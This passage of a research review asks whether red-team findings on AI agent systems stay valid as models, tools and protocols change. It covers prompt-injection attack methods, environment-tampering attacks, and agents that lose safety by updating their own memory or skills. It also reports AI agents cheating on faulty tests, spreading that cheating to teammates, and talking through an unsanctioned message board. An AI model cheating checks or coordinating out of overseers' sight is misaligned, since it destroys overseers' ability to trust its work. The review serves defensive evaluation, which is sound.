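He and colleagues then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection, rewarding it for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. They tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attack methods not used in the training. One method used fixed text, and the other two rewrote their attacks over up to 250 attempts per task. The most successful method hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's attacks in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's smaller collection in only 11.

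They repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B and with a second kind of training, in which the model imitates recorded examples of good behaviour. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, in which the most successful method hijacked each model.

| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewards | 10 | 11 |
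| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |

The larger collection gave the worse result in three of the four setups, but the sample is small. Two of the gaps are one task each, and another is two tasks. Even the largest gap, eight tasks, would appear about one time in ten between equally vulnerable models if the two sets of results were independent. He and colleagues also deliberately chose hard tasks, from those on which fixed attacks had already hijacked the untrained Qwen3-4B, so the counts don't estimate how often attacks would succeed on ordinary tasks.

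In the study, two-thirds more attacks against Qwen3-4B brought no clear benefit, but this is not enough to conclude that a higher success rate makes the training worse.

He and colleagues suspect that the tools kept reusing the same strategies. To check, they had a language model describe the strategy behind each successful attack, and condensed the descriptions into a dictionary of 32 basic strategies. They rebuilt this dictionary at nine points during each tool's run. Another model then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the dictionary explained a set of attacks from other sources. If a tool kept discovering new strategies, its score should have kept rising. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stalled or fell after the second point.

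A third tool, PIPETTE-Red, earns an extra reward when an attack succeeds through a strategy that the dictionary doesn't explain. It reached about 0.60. Training on its attacks also left the fewest hijacked tasks in all four setups, between 1 and 8 out of 40. This fits the explanation, but PIPETTE-Red also collected more attacks than either of the other tools, which may have helped. He et al. acknowledge that they haven't checked the scoring model against human judgement, and that narrow coverage may not be the only cause.

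An owner who receives 7,000 working attacks may thus have learned about only a handful of weaknesses.

### Four hundred attacks on an unchanged target

Even a tester with a good list of techniques gets different results from one run to the next. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) measured this by running AI attackers against the same setup 400 times. The target was an ordinary server with three deliberate weaknesses: a web shop with an exploitable database, a remote login with a weak password, and a file server that let anyone in. Because the target was not an agent system, the study is informative about attackers rather than agents' defences.

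Four models made 100 attempts each over about 60 hours in March 2026. Every attempt used the same prompt and control program and lasted at most 25 steps. The models are well behind today's best, so the spread between runs matters more here than the success rates.

| Model | No service broken | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 0 | 7 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31 | 6 | 2 | 61 |
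| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 6 | 38 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 21 | 18 | 36 | 25 |

A single run with Qwen could easily have led to any of the four possible conclusions about the server. The order of attack phases also varied between runs, with 98 different sequences in GPT-4o-mini's 100 runs, compared with 48 for Gemini.

Gemini was the most reliable attacker, but it never took a password from the file server and tried it on the remote login. Claude didn't either, while the weaker models Qwen and GPT-4o-mini did so in 57 and 49 runs. Erdem can't tell whether the difference comes from the models themselves or from how much of the earlier conversation each could still see. Either way, an owner who chose the model with the best success rate would have had no warning about reused passwords.

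Claude's success rate at breaking into the web shop's database also fell, from 84 percent in its first 50 runs to 54 percent in its last 50. The rate fell because Anthropic's service was overloaded, not because the server had become safer. Of Claude's 1,135 requests, 91 failed, which cut 39 runs short. An earlier draft of the paper counted these failures as Claude refusing to attack. Erdem found the mistake by going back through the full logs, so a tester who had kept only the success rates could not have corrected it.

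The comparison between models is less reliable than the variation found within each one, because Claude ran with a setting that made its output more random than the other models' output, and the models did not all attack the same copy of the server.

Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target. That is a sensible minimum for describing how one attacker performs, but 30 runs would reveal only large differences between two versions of a system.

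### What thirty clean runs rule out

The formula that gave a limit of 0.57 percent for 520 clean prompts gives, for 30 clean runs,

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

At 95 percent confidence, a technique that failed in all 30 runs could still succeed in nearly one run out of ten. When every run fails, dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates this upper limit, which gives 10 percent for 30 runs and 3 percent for 100. Lowering the limit to 1 percent takes 299 runs without a success.

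The red team at the invoice company tried each of its 30 failed techniques 25 times, so any of them could have a true success rate of up to 11 percent. That matters a great deal because an attacker can mail in dozens of invoices and needs only one to succeed to steal money.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, and they often aren't. Twenty-five light rewordings of one injection may all fail for the same reason and so amount to little more than one try. In Erdem's study, 398 of the 400 runs reused saved results from an earlier scan of the server.

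An upper limit calculated from one attacker's runs applies only to that attacker. Gemini reused a password in 0 of 100 runs, which puts its true rate below about 3 percent. Qwen's rate was 57 percent against a server with the same weaknesses. More clean runs with Gemini would have lowered the limit and made the server look safer without helping anyone find the problem.

### When an unchanged system seems to get worse

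Say the invoice company upgrades its model, tests again, and finds a successful attack that wasn't in the first report. The upgrade may have introduced the vulnerability, but the new result could also be due to chance or to the second team trying something the first team didn't.

Chance alone can make an upgrade seem to have created a vulnerability. A technique that works one time in 20, both before and after the upgrade, has a 28 percent chance (0.95²⁵) of failing in all 25 attempts of the first test. It has a 72 percent chance of succeeding at least once in the 25 attempts of the second. The chance that the first test is clean and the second is not is therefore 20 percent, although the technique's success rate hasn't changed. If several of the 30 techniques are like this, the company will probably get at least one false alarm.

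Changing techniques between tests can mislead the company even if every attack works either always or never. In the AgentDojo experiments, an owner who tested with Climbing the Hill and later with AutoPI's full sweep would have seen at least ten new techniques succeed against the same model. This will happen more often as red-teaming tools improve, because owners will use the newest tool for each retest.

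The opposite error is just as easy to make. If the company had upgraded its model halfway through Claude's 100 runs, the drop from 84 to 54 percent would have looked like a successful repair.

The company can distinguish these cases by running the new attack many times on the configuration that the first team tested. If the attack succeeds there, the weakness is older than the upgrade, and the first report was incomplete rather than stale. If it fails in all 25 attempts on the old configuration and succeeds in about half of 25 attempts on the upgraded system, the upgrade is almost certainly responsible. A single success after the upgrade would be weak evidence. The comparison also requires the old model, prompts and tool servers to still be available, and the company controls only some of those.

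## Experiments that change the agents, their tools or their connections

In laboratory experiments, researchers have kept the task the same and compared safety results before and after changing the agent software, the tools, the memory or what agents can see of one another. The results changed a great deal, often with no change to the model. But the researchers usually chose what to change, and some chose changes meant to cause problems, so the size of these effects is a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary update.

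### A fixed task in a changing environment

*OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing platform with 10,513 scenarios in 50 fields of work. Each scenario has an ordinary task, a simulated workplace and a hidden safety rule, which a program checks at the end. The shortest successful run takes a median of 97 tool calls, compared with two in AgentDojo.

An attacking program alters the agent's surroundings over several rounds, while the task and the safety rule stay the same. In each round, the program proposes changes, the platform discards any that the agent's software doesn't support, and the agent attempts the task. The attacking program then uses the score to choose its next changes. It can alter eight surfaces, each with a rough counterpart in the invoice system.

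| Surface | Counterpart in the invoice system |
|---|---|
| Workspace | The folder of invoices and purchase orders |
| Instructions | The text that tells an agent what to do |
| Skills | Saved procedures, such as how to handle a refund |
| Tools | The transfer tool |
| MCP servers | The document server and the payments server |
| Short-term memory | The latest messages between the agents |
| Plan state | The planner's list of remaining steps |
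| Long-term memory | The list of known suppliers and their accounts |

Chen and colleagues ran each of 15 agent programs on five models, for 75 pairs in all. They counted an attack as successful only if both a checking program and a judge model confirmed it. The attack success rate was 85.0 percent over all pairs. By model, it ranged from 59.2 percent with Claude Opus 4.8 to 94.7 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

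Compared with a version that could change only the instructions, the full attack did better by 1.8 to 2.7 percentage points in simple scenarios and by 17.2 to 17.6 points in the most complex ones. A red team that works only through instructions may therefore miss little in a small system but miss more as the owner adds tools and files.

The agent software also affects how often attacks succeed. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 38.2 percent of the time when it ran inside Aider, a coding agent, and 65.4 percent of the time inside GitHub's Copilot CLI. Part of this gap arises because Aider finished only 82 percent of the ordinary tasks with that model, compared with 99 percent for Copilot CLI, and an agent that can't finish its work often can't finish the harmful part either. Chen and colleagues therefore accounted first for the model and the rate of task completion, which together explain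 91.3 percent of the variation in attack success. The choice of agent software explains a further 7.6 percent. With 15 agents and only 75 pairs, chance alone would probably produce about 2 of those 7.6 percentage points. An owner who moves the same model to different agent software should not rely on the old result.

In 10,000 successful attacks, agents took a median of 37 actions between reading the altered material and doing something unsafe. The gap was at least 20 actions in about three-quarters of cases, so a test that stops sooner than that would miss most of these failures.

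Some of the failures resemble stale results on a small scale. For example, an agent checks risky content but doesn't check it again when it later reappears in a place the agent trusts. In other cases, a tool keeps its name and inputs but its destination changes, so the same plan has a different effect. Attackers who could change only the tools still succeeded 71.4 percent of the time.

The 85.0 percent is best read as what a capable attacker could achieve with broad access to a system's surroundings. None of these figures measures how quickly results go stale through ordinary updates, because the attacking program chose changes that would cause harm, learned from its failures and had several rounds to succeed. An owner could make ten ordinary updates without reopening any attack. The program also had more access than most attackers would. Someone who can only send invoices to the company,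 for example, controls a small part of the workspace and can't edit the agents' instructions or memory directly.

### Agents that can see one another's work

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) changed what agents could see of their teammates' work, without involving an attacker. The study covers 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and measures reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by cheating.

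Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Agents were told not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated.

Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those whose record held only honest work. Someone who had tested the agents one at a time would have reported a cheating rate of 7 percent, which would have been badly wrong for the team.

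A small change to the prompt also had a large effect. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, and with an empty team record, 4 of 68 did. An owner could easily add such a sentence as documentation, assume it is harmless, and see no reason to test again.

An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82 percent when the record showed it as accepted.

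The results depended heavily on the model. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A model upgrade could therefore introduce this problem or remove it.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the record didn't label any code as accepted. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 percent to 30 percent in three rounds.

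The effect did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that started with an empty record. When the conversation was cleared and a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. Most of the effect therefore seems to have depended on the conversation itself.

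Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The figures therefore don't measure how often teams of deployed agents go wrong, but they are strong evidence against assuming that a result for one agent still holds once that agent can read the work of others. Suppose the invoice company gives its agents a shared log of past payments, each marked "approved". After one bad approval, the other agents might treat similar payments as fine. A red team would have to test for this with a bad entry already in the log, because the problem probably wouldn't appear with a clean log.

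Agents may also have connections that the owner doesn't know about. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises an August 2026 finding by the evaluation group METR that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. A list of permitted connections can therefore be out of date even if nobody has edited the system. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that agents can hide coordination in messages that look ordinary, so reading the logs may not solve this.

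### Agents that change themselves

Some agents save lessons from past tasks and use them later. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* uses the term "self-evolving" only for agents that make such updates as part of their own operation. The updates can change memory, saved skills or the model. Ordinary use therefore changes these agents' configuration, and there may be no new release to prompt a retest.

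*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured the safety of such agents before and after they changed themselves. The table shows how two of them responded to requests for harmful code.

| What the agent changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4 percent | 54.4 percent | 0.6 percent | 20.6 percent |
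| Workflow | 36.3 percent | 5.6 percent | 54.4 percent | 83.1 percent |

The memory agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model from 2025. It worked through three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and saved a summary of its successful strategies. Nobody attacked it or gave it harmful examples, and the model itself did not change.

In the workflow experiment, an optimiser rearranged an agent's steps over 20 rounds to improve its programming score. The final workflow made three independent attempts at a problem and chose the best. This seemingly innocuous design was risky because the selection step favoured detailed answers, and for harmful requests the most detailed answer was often the most dangerous. In one case, the workflow passed over a harmless simulation and chose a program that actually contacted an attacker's server.

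In 25 test cases, an agent built a tool for a harmless task and then received a similar task with a security risk. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases on average, either because the tool was flawed or because they used it carelessly. There is no earlier figure to compare this with, so it doesn't show whether the agents became less safe.

Shao and colleagues also tracked some systems over time. Models that trained themselves lost safety gradually, but a customer service agent with a growing memory seemed stable for 50 rounds and then suddenly became unsafe by round 60. In between, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. The agent would have passed a test at round 50, but that result would have been out of date within ten rounds. This was a single agent with ten test questions,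 so it can't establish how common sudden failures are, but it shows that a stable record is weak evidence about the next few rounds.

Later studies found similar effects with better controls. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents built on seven models build up memories from harmless tasks only. Attack success rose for every model on all three sets of safety tests. The rise was 6 to 14 percentage points on BrowserART, which tests browser agents, and about 2 to 7 points on Agent-SafetyBench. When Zhao and colleagues retested household agents every 20 steps, the attack success rate climbed early and stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level.

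Attacks succeeded more often because of what the memories contained, not because they made the input longer. Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing the memories with extra instructions of the same length. On BrowserART, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 37 percent of the time with neither, 51 percent with the memories and 38 percent with the extra instructions. Memories of successful tasks mostly describe how to complete a task, and rarely when to refuse one.

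*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each self-changing agent with a twin that could not change itself. In the main results, the self-changing agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the twins failed none. These results overstate the difference, because the search for tests favoured ones that the twin would pass and the self-changing agent would fail. Across every version of the tests that the search tried, the self-changing agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 percent) and the twins failed 833 (24 percent). Even this gap may be too large, because the search was still aimed at finding tests that only the self-changing agent would fail. In one failure, an agent had rewritten a tool so that hiding sensitive data became optional, much as the payments firm did with the account number.

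Owners have a good reason to accept some of this risk. In the main SEABench results, the self-changing agents completed 47.2 percent of tasks, while their twins completed 35.7 percent.

In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether harm can outlast an attack. Their agents alternated between malicious and harmless tasks and saved procedures as skills. Mao and colleagues then deleted everything except the skills and gave the agents only harmless tasks in a new session. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method had saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. For example, a user might ask an agent to set up a script that sends private settings to an outside address and save it as the standard setup. Someone who later asks for the standard setup then gets the leak too.

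Checking each skill when the agent saved it and again when the agent used it cut harm in the new session from 21.3 to 4.0 percent. Shao and colleagues tried a simpler fix. They told an agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, which lowered attack success from 20.6 to 13.1 percent. Neither fix restored the original level of safety.

If the invoice system saved skills, a red team's own attacks could also leave unsafe ones behind, and later tests would measure the damaged system. The team should attack a copy and restore its memory and skills to the same saved state before each run. The report would apply to that state, which the owner would need to keep to repeat the test.

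### Message formats that agents negotiate

Agents can also change the protocol they use to communicate. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) introduced Agora, which lets agents agree on message formats without human involvement.

In one example, a booking agent asks a weather agent for forecasts in plain English. Both agents call a language model for every exchange, which is expensive, so they negotiate a fixed format for their messages. A request contains only a place and a date, and a reply contains a temperature, an amount of rain and one of four words for the weather. The agents save this agreement as a protocol document and identify it by its hash, a short code calculated from the text. Each agent then writes a small program to handle these messages and stops calling the model for them.

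Negotiating and programming the new format cost 4.3 cents, while each exchange in English cost 2 cents on average, so the format paid for itself by its third use. In a larger demonstration, 100 agents shared their protocol documents and handled 1,000 requests for $7.67, compared with $36.23 in plain English. So agents trying to save money have a strong incentive to change their formats often.

Such a change could make a system safer, since a message with only a place and a date leaves little room for hidden instructions. But it would also make an old red-team report hard to interpret. The red team would have attacked a language model reading English, while most messages would now go to a program that nobody has tested. Agora's agents also return to English when a program fails, so an attacker might be able to force them back to it by sending a message that the program can't read.

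The hash reveals only some changes. Any edit to the protocol document changes the hash, but each agent writes its own program from the document, and the hash doesn't cover those programs. Two agents could therefore use the same document and handle the same message differently.

There is little direct evidence on how serious these risks are. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) notes that Agora's design assumes cooperative agents and that research on Agora had not rigorously tested it under attack.

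### Evidence that old findings keep their value

Records from a large online game, Tensor Trust, suggest that a red-team report loses value more slowly than the experiments so far indicate, at least for the attacks that worked. Each player guarded a virtual bank account with instructions to a language model and tried to break into other players' accounts by submitting text. Players could read every attack made against them. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024.

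A hijack here means getting the model to grant access directly, without first stealing the access code. Of the successful hijacks analysed, 23.2 percent used a text that the attacker had received from someone else before first using it. Players mostly copied attacks that had worked. Within a week, they reused 10.0 percent of the attacks that had broken their own defences, compared with 0.03 percent of similar attacks that were circulating but had never reached them.

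Repairs also worked. After a player changed a defence in response to a breach, attacks from the same family succeeded 24.5 percentage points less often against that player, relative to other defenders. A family included close variants of a text, so the repairs did more than block one exact wording.

These attackers often reused old attacks, which is a good reason to keep replaying such attacks in a regression suite. But more than three-quarters of the successful hijacks used texts that the attacker had not previously received, so blocking familiar attacks would not have been enough.

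The game also differs from the invoice system in ways that probably made attack reuse more common. Players received working attacks and were rewarded for using them, and most of the defences ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a single model with no tools. Players also weren't randomly assigned to repair their defences, so those who did may have differed from those who didn't. The study is better evidence about the habits of human attackers than about whether an old attack still works after a protocol change.

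### The missing before-and-after experiment

None of these studies ran one full red team on a working system before and after a real protocol revision. Anbiaee and colleagues rated the risks of protocol updates, but only by qualitative judgement. Kim and Kang came closer by replaying identical tool calls on two releases, but they compared how the tools behaved and did not run a red team. Franco tested two successive Anthropic models, but changed the attacker as well as the target.

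The twins in SEABench are a good starting point. The experimenters would build two copies of a system, one for each version of the protocol, with the same models, prompts, tools, permissions and memory. Changing only the protocol is hard because a new version usually comes with new client and server software. If the new software can still use the old protocol, a third copy running the new software with the old protocol would help separate the effects of the two changes.

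Several red teams would then attack each copy with the same budget. The experimenters should assign teams to copies at random and keep them from sharing results, since a team that had attacked one copy would reuse its ideas on the other. They should also alternate runs between the copies, so that an outage like the one in Erdem's study affects both equally. The teams' software must support the new protocol.

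Afterwards, the experimenters would replay every successful attack on both copies, many times.

| Who found the attack | Works on the old version | Works on the new version | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams on the old version | Yes | Yes | The old finding still holds |
| Teams on the old version | Yes | No | The revision blocked this form of the attack |
| Teams on the new version | No | Yes | The revision opened a new route |
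| Teams on the new version | Yes | Yes | The teams on the old version missed it |

Without the replays, the attacks in the last row would look like new vulnerabilities. When an attack stops working, the teams should also try to adapt it.

Some teams should attack a second, identical copy of the old version. Comparing their findings with those of the teams attacking the first copy would show how much red teams disagree when nothing has changed. If the findings on the old and new versions differ by no more than that, the experiment has found no clear effect of the revision.

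The experiment would need many more runs than red teams usually make. The teams would need about 200 attempts on each copy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in one technique's success rate from 10 to 20 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Testing 30 techniques on both copies would therefore take 12,000 runs. The invoice company's red team made only 25 attempts per technique. With that many, the rate would have to rise from 10 percent to roughly 45 percent for the teams to have the same chance of detecting the change.

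The experimenters would also have to repeat the comparison on several systems before applying the result to any others, because a revision that closes an attack route in one system may open one in another with different tools.

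## Measurements of how often deployed tools change

In the laboratory experiments, researchers decided what to change and when. An owner also needs to know how often tools change in ordinary use, and some of that information is public for MCP tools. The official MCP registry is a catalogue where anyone can list a tool server. Each record contains the server's name, version, and a short description, along with either the software packages to install or the web address to connect to.

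### Eighty-nine days of registry records

In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (August 2026, since corrected by its author), Bharti reconstructed 120 observations of the registry, dated from 30 April to 28 July. Over that period the registry grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966, and 19,099 different servers appeared in it. For each observation, Bharti hashed each server's whole record and, separately, its description, so that a change in either text would produce a different hash.

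Over 30 days, 11.9 percent of the servers in the registry at the start changed their record, and 3.3 percent changed their description. Three non-overlapping periods gave 11.4, 11.9 and 12.3 percent for the records, so the monthly figure is fairly steady. Over 89 days the share was 19.1 percent, but this is less reliable because Bharti could follow only the earliest servers for that long.

These figures cover registry records, which limit a description to 100 characters and omit the longer tool descriptions that an agent reads. A server's tools can change while its record stays the same, and Bharti warns against treating servers with stable records as safe to leave untested.

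### The compounding mistake

On the median day, 1.47 percent of the records changed. It is tempting to turn this into a monthly figure by compounding. If each record has a 1.465 percent chance of changing every day (the unrounded rate), the share that has changed after 30 days should be

1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 0.358

This prediction of 35.8 percent is three times the measured share, and the gap widens with time.

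| Days | Records changed, predicted by compounding | Records changed, measured | Descriptions changed, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35.8 percent | 11.9 percent | 3.3 percent |
| 60 | 58.7 percent | 16.3 percent | 5.5 percent |
| 89 | 73.1 percent | 19.1 percent | 6.9 percent |

The formula assumes that all servers are equally likely to change, so that most changes are to servers that haven't changed before. If one server in a registry of 100 publishes an update every day and the other 99 never do, the daily rate is 1 percent. Compounding that rate over 30 days gives 26 changed servers, although only one has changed.

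The real registry is a milder version of this. Of the 18,748 servers that Bharti observed often enough, 14,096 never changed. The other 4,652 changed 15,805 times in total. The most active 5 percent of servers accounted for 61 percent of all changes, and the top 1 percent for 27 percent.

According to registry dates, 36.7 percent of servers' current versions were less than 30 days old. This is very close to the incorrect compounded prediction but doesn't confirm it, because the share includes servers that had just joined and doesn't follow a fixed group over time.

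Bharti made the opposite mistake in the first version of the paper, using the share of servers that change to estimate how many descriptions a reviewer would have to recheck. The estimate was about 20 a day. Counting the changes directly gave 38.7 a day, because some servers change repeatedly and others change soon after joining. An owner needs the number of changes to plan rechecking, and the share of servers that changed to know how many old results still match the current text.

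### Rechecking the servers that changed before

If most changes come from a few servers, a reviewer with limited time might recheck only those. Bharti tested this by ranking servers on their changes in the first 44 days and then checking which ones changed afterwards. A second test used the first 60 days.

Checking the top 5 percent of servers caught 26 to 29 percent of the known servers whose records later changed. It caught only about 20 percent of those whose descriptions later changed, four times as many as checking the same number of servers at random.

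Past changes help predict future ones. Of the servers that rewrote their description in the first half of the study, 13.8 percent did so again in the second half, compared with 2.8 percent of the others. But after 44 days, only 613 of 12,193 servers had changed their description, so a 5 percent budget covered nearly all of them. At the two rates above, about 85 of the 613 and about 324 of the rest would change their description later. Even a perfect ranking of the 613 would catch only about a fifth of the servers that later changed. The rates come from a slightly different group of servers, but the result matches what Bharti measured.

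The ranking also can't include servers that have not yet joined. When these new arrivals are counted, the top 5 percent included only about 10 percent of all servers that changed their description. New servers are the most likely to change. In a group that Bharti could follow from the start, the rate fell from 20.2 record changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 by the tenth week.

Bharti instead recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, and rechecking the whole registry at regular intervals. Rechecking changed descriptions would have meant about 39 checks a day at the end of the study. Rechecking the whole registry would add an average of about 2,700 a day if done weekly, or 630 if done monthly.

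The sweep can catch errors unrelated to a new change. Bharti runs a scanner that assesses registry descriptions, and 747 of its 18,543 verdicts referred to text that was no longer in the registry. For 379 of these, the text was already out of date when the scanner assessed it, because the scanner was reading an old copy. Only 13 of the 747 verdicts had passed their expiry date, so waiting for verdicts to expire would have left nearly all of them in place.

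Bharti has a commercial interest in this advice. Bharti's business, MCP Index, owns the scanner and offers a free program that stores a tool's definition and holds any call to the tool if the definition has changed in an important way. The recommendation rests mainly on data that Bharti has released, so others can check it, but the scanner's figures are not public. The study can't show how often the program would be useful, because the program compares live tool definitions and the study had only registry records.

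The weakness of ranking is a problem for someone who reviews thousands of servers, but the invoice company uses only two and can check both every time. The two servers' own histories are also more informative than the registry average. Servers whose record changed in the first half of Bharti's study had a 31 percent chance of changing again in the second half, compared with 4 percent for the rest.

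### What changes from one version to the next

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), a census from September 2026, found what looks like a much higher rate. It covers all 21,643 servers in the registry at one point in August, with 72,606 published versions. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared each version with the next. Over their whole history, 51.1 percent of these servers had changed their description, their software packages or the address of their remote endpoint, where clients connect to a server over the internet.

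Kraishan calls a change "silent" if it alters a server's meaning or destination but not its identifiers, and 40.6 percent of the 8,900 servers had at least one such change. The term is a little misleading, because every one of these changes came with a new version number, so an owner watching the registry would have known that something was different. Most of the servers in this group had a rewritten description, and Kraishan counts every rewrite as silent, even if it only corrects a typo.

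More worrying, 370 servers (4.2 percent) moved their endpoint to a different host but kept their name in the registry. Kraishan thinks most were routine moves to a new hosting provider. But neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover, and MCP doesn't notify clients of the change. If the payments server moved, the invoice company could no longer learn much from its old test about the computer that now receives its transfer requests.

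Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for signs of security weaknesses. The odds of a serious finding were 2.96 times as high for servers with a silent change as for servers without one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.56 to 3.42. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. For example, if 7 percent of servers without a silent change had a serious finding, about 18 percent of servers with a silent change would have one.

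The scanner matches patterns in the code and raises many false alarms. Kraishan checked 294 of its findings by hand and judged 165 to be real, a precision of 0.56. Precision ranged from 0.93 for software dependencies without a fixed version to 0.17 for command injection, a flaw that lets outsiders run commands on the server. After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimates that about 7.6 percent of the scanned servers have a serious weakness, compared with the 11.1 percent that the scanner reported.

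The odds ratio doesn't show that silent changes cause weaknesses. Rewriting a 100-character description can hardly put a flaw into the code. Kraishan suggests that careless development leads to both the silent changes and the weaknesses. Project size and age could also explain part of the association, because larger and older projects had more serious findings and may have had more occasions to change. The ratio of 2.96 is not adjusted for either. False alarms could raise or lower the ratio, depending on whether they are more common in the servers that change.

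It is therefore reasonable to examine servers with silent changes first, but an owner can't tell from a silent change alone whether an old red-team result is now wrong.

### Why the two rates differ

Bharti's 11.9 percent and Kraishan's 51.1 percent answer different questions.

| | Bharti | Kraishan |
|---|---|---|
| Servers included | All servers in the registry at the start of a period | Servers with at least two published versions |
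| Time covered | 30 days | Each server's whole history, up to 11 months |
| What counts as a change | Any change to the record | A change to the description, packages or endpoint |
| Share that changed | 11.9 percent | 51.1 percent |

The measured rate of change depends most on which servers a study counts. Lane (2026), in *MCP Wrote Itself the Deprecation Policy It Has Not Written for You*, counted 20,359 servers in the registry and found that 59.5 percent had published only one version. Kraishan's data give nearly the same share, 59 percent, but Kraishan's calculation leaves these servers out. If they are included as unchanged, Kraishan's 4,547 changed servers are 21 percent of the registry, close to Bharti's 19.1 percent over 89 days.

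Two differences between the studies help explain why the figure for 11 months is not higher than the figure for three. The registry had only 3,510 servers at the end of April, so more than four-fifths of the servers in Kraishan's census had been there for four months or less. Bharti also counted any change to a record, while Kraishan looked at three fields. Allowing for these differences, the two studies broadly agree.

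Neither rate describes the tools that people use, because many registry entries don't lead to a working server. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, picked 400 servers at random from those that users install on their own computers through npm, a common source of JavaScript software. Only 195 started properly, while 53 needed credentials and 150 failed to start. Abandoned servers probably change less often than those in active use. If so, the registry average understates how often a working system's tools change.

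The registry is also growing quickly. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had 49,562 records by 24 October 2026, and that most of the remote endpoints that could be classified still answered only to older versions of MCP. Since new servers change most, a rate of change from the spring may be too low for a registry with many new servers.

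### Changes in the tools themselves

The registry studies can't measure changes in the tools, because none of the 72,606 version records in Kraishan's census contains a tool definition. Lane points out that publishers must give each server release a unique version, but that no such rule exists for individual tools. Agents decide which tool to call by reading the tools' names and descriptions, so a publisher who rewrites one sentence of a description may change how agents behave. A check that covers only the format of requests would miss the change.

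*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected tool definitions directly from 515 working servers with 9,273 past versions, and compared each server's original tools with those in its latest version. Developers had modified 32.5 percent of the original tools and removed 22.1 percent, so fewer than half were unchanged.

This rate is much higher than in the registry studies, but the servers were also much more active, averaging 18 versions each. The figure can't be converted to a monthly rate because it covers each server's whole version history, not a fixed time span. It is most relevant to an owner who installed an early version of an actively developed server and later moves to the newest one.

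Liu and colleagues also checked 1,869 remote servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7 to 52.0 percent. An owner who depends on a server that has disappeared can't rerun an old attack against it, and a replacement server would need its own tests.

A tool can start giving different answers even when its version hasn't changed. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fixed the versions of 16 real MCP servers and sent identical requests to 59 of the servers' tools, repeating them 11 times over 11 weeks. Answers from seven tools changed by more than their usual variation.

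Three of the seven report the weather, so their answers were expected to change. A fourth recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. Its answers drifted further from the originals over time, and by day 55 they differed as much as the researchers' measure allows. The last three changed when the researchers reinstalled the same versions of the servers, because the servers use a supporting library whose version isn't fixed. The reinstallation brought in a release of that library that words its error messages differently.

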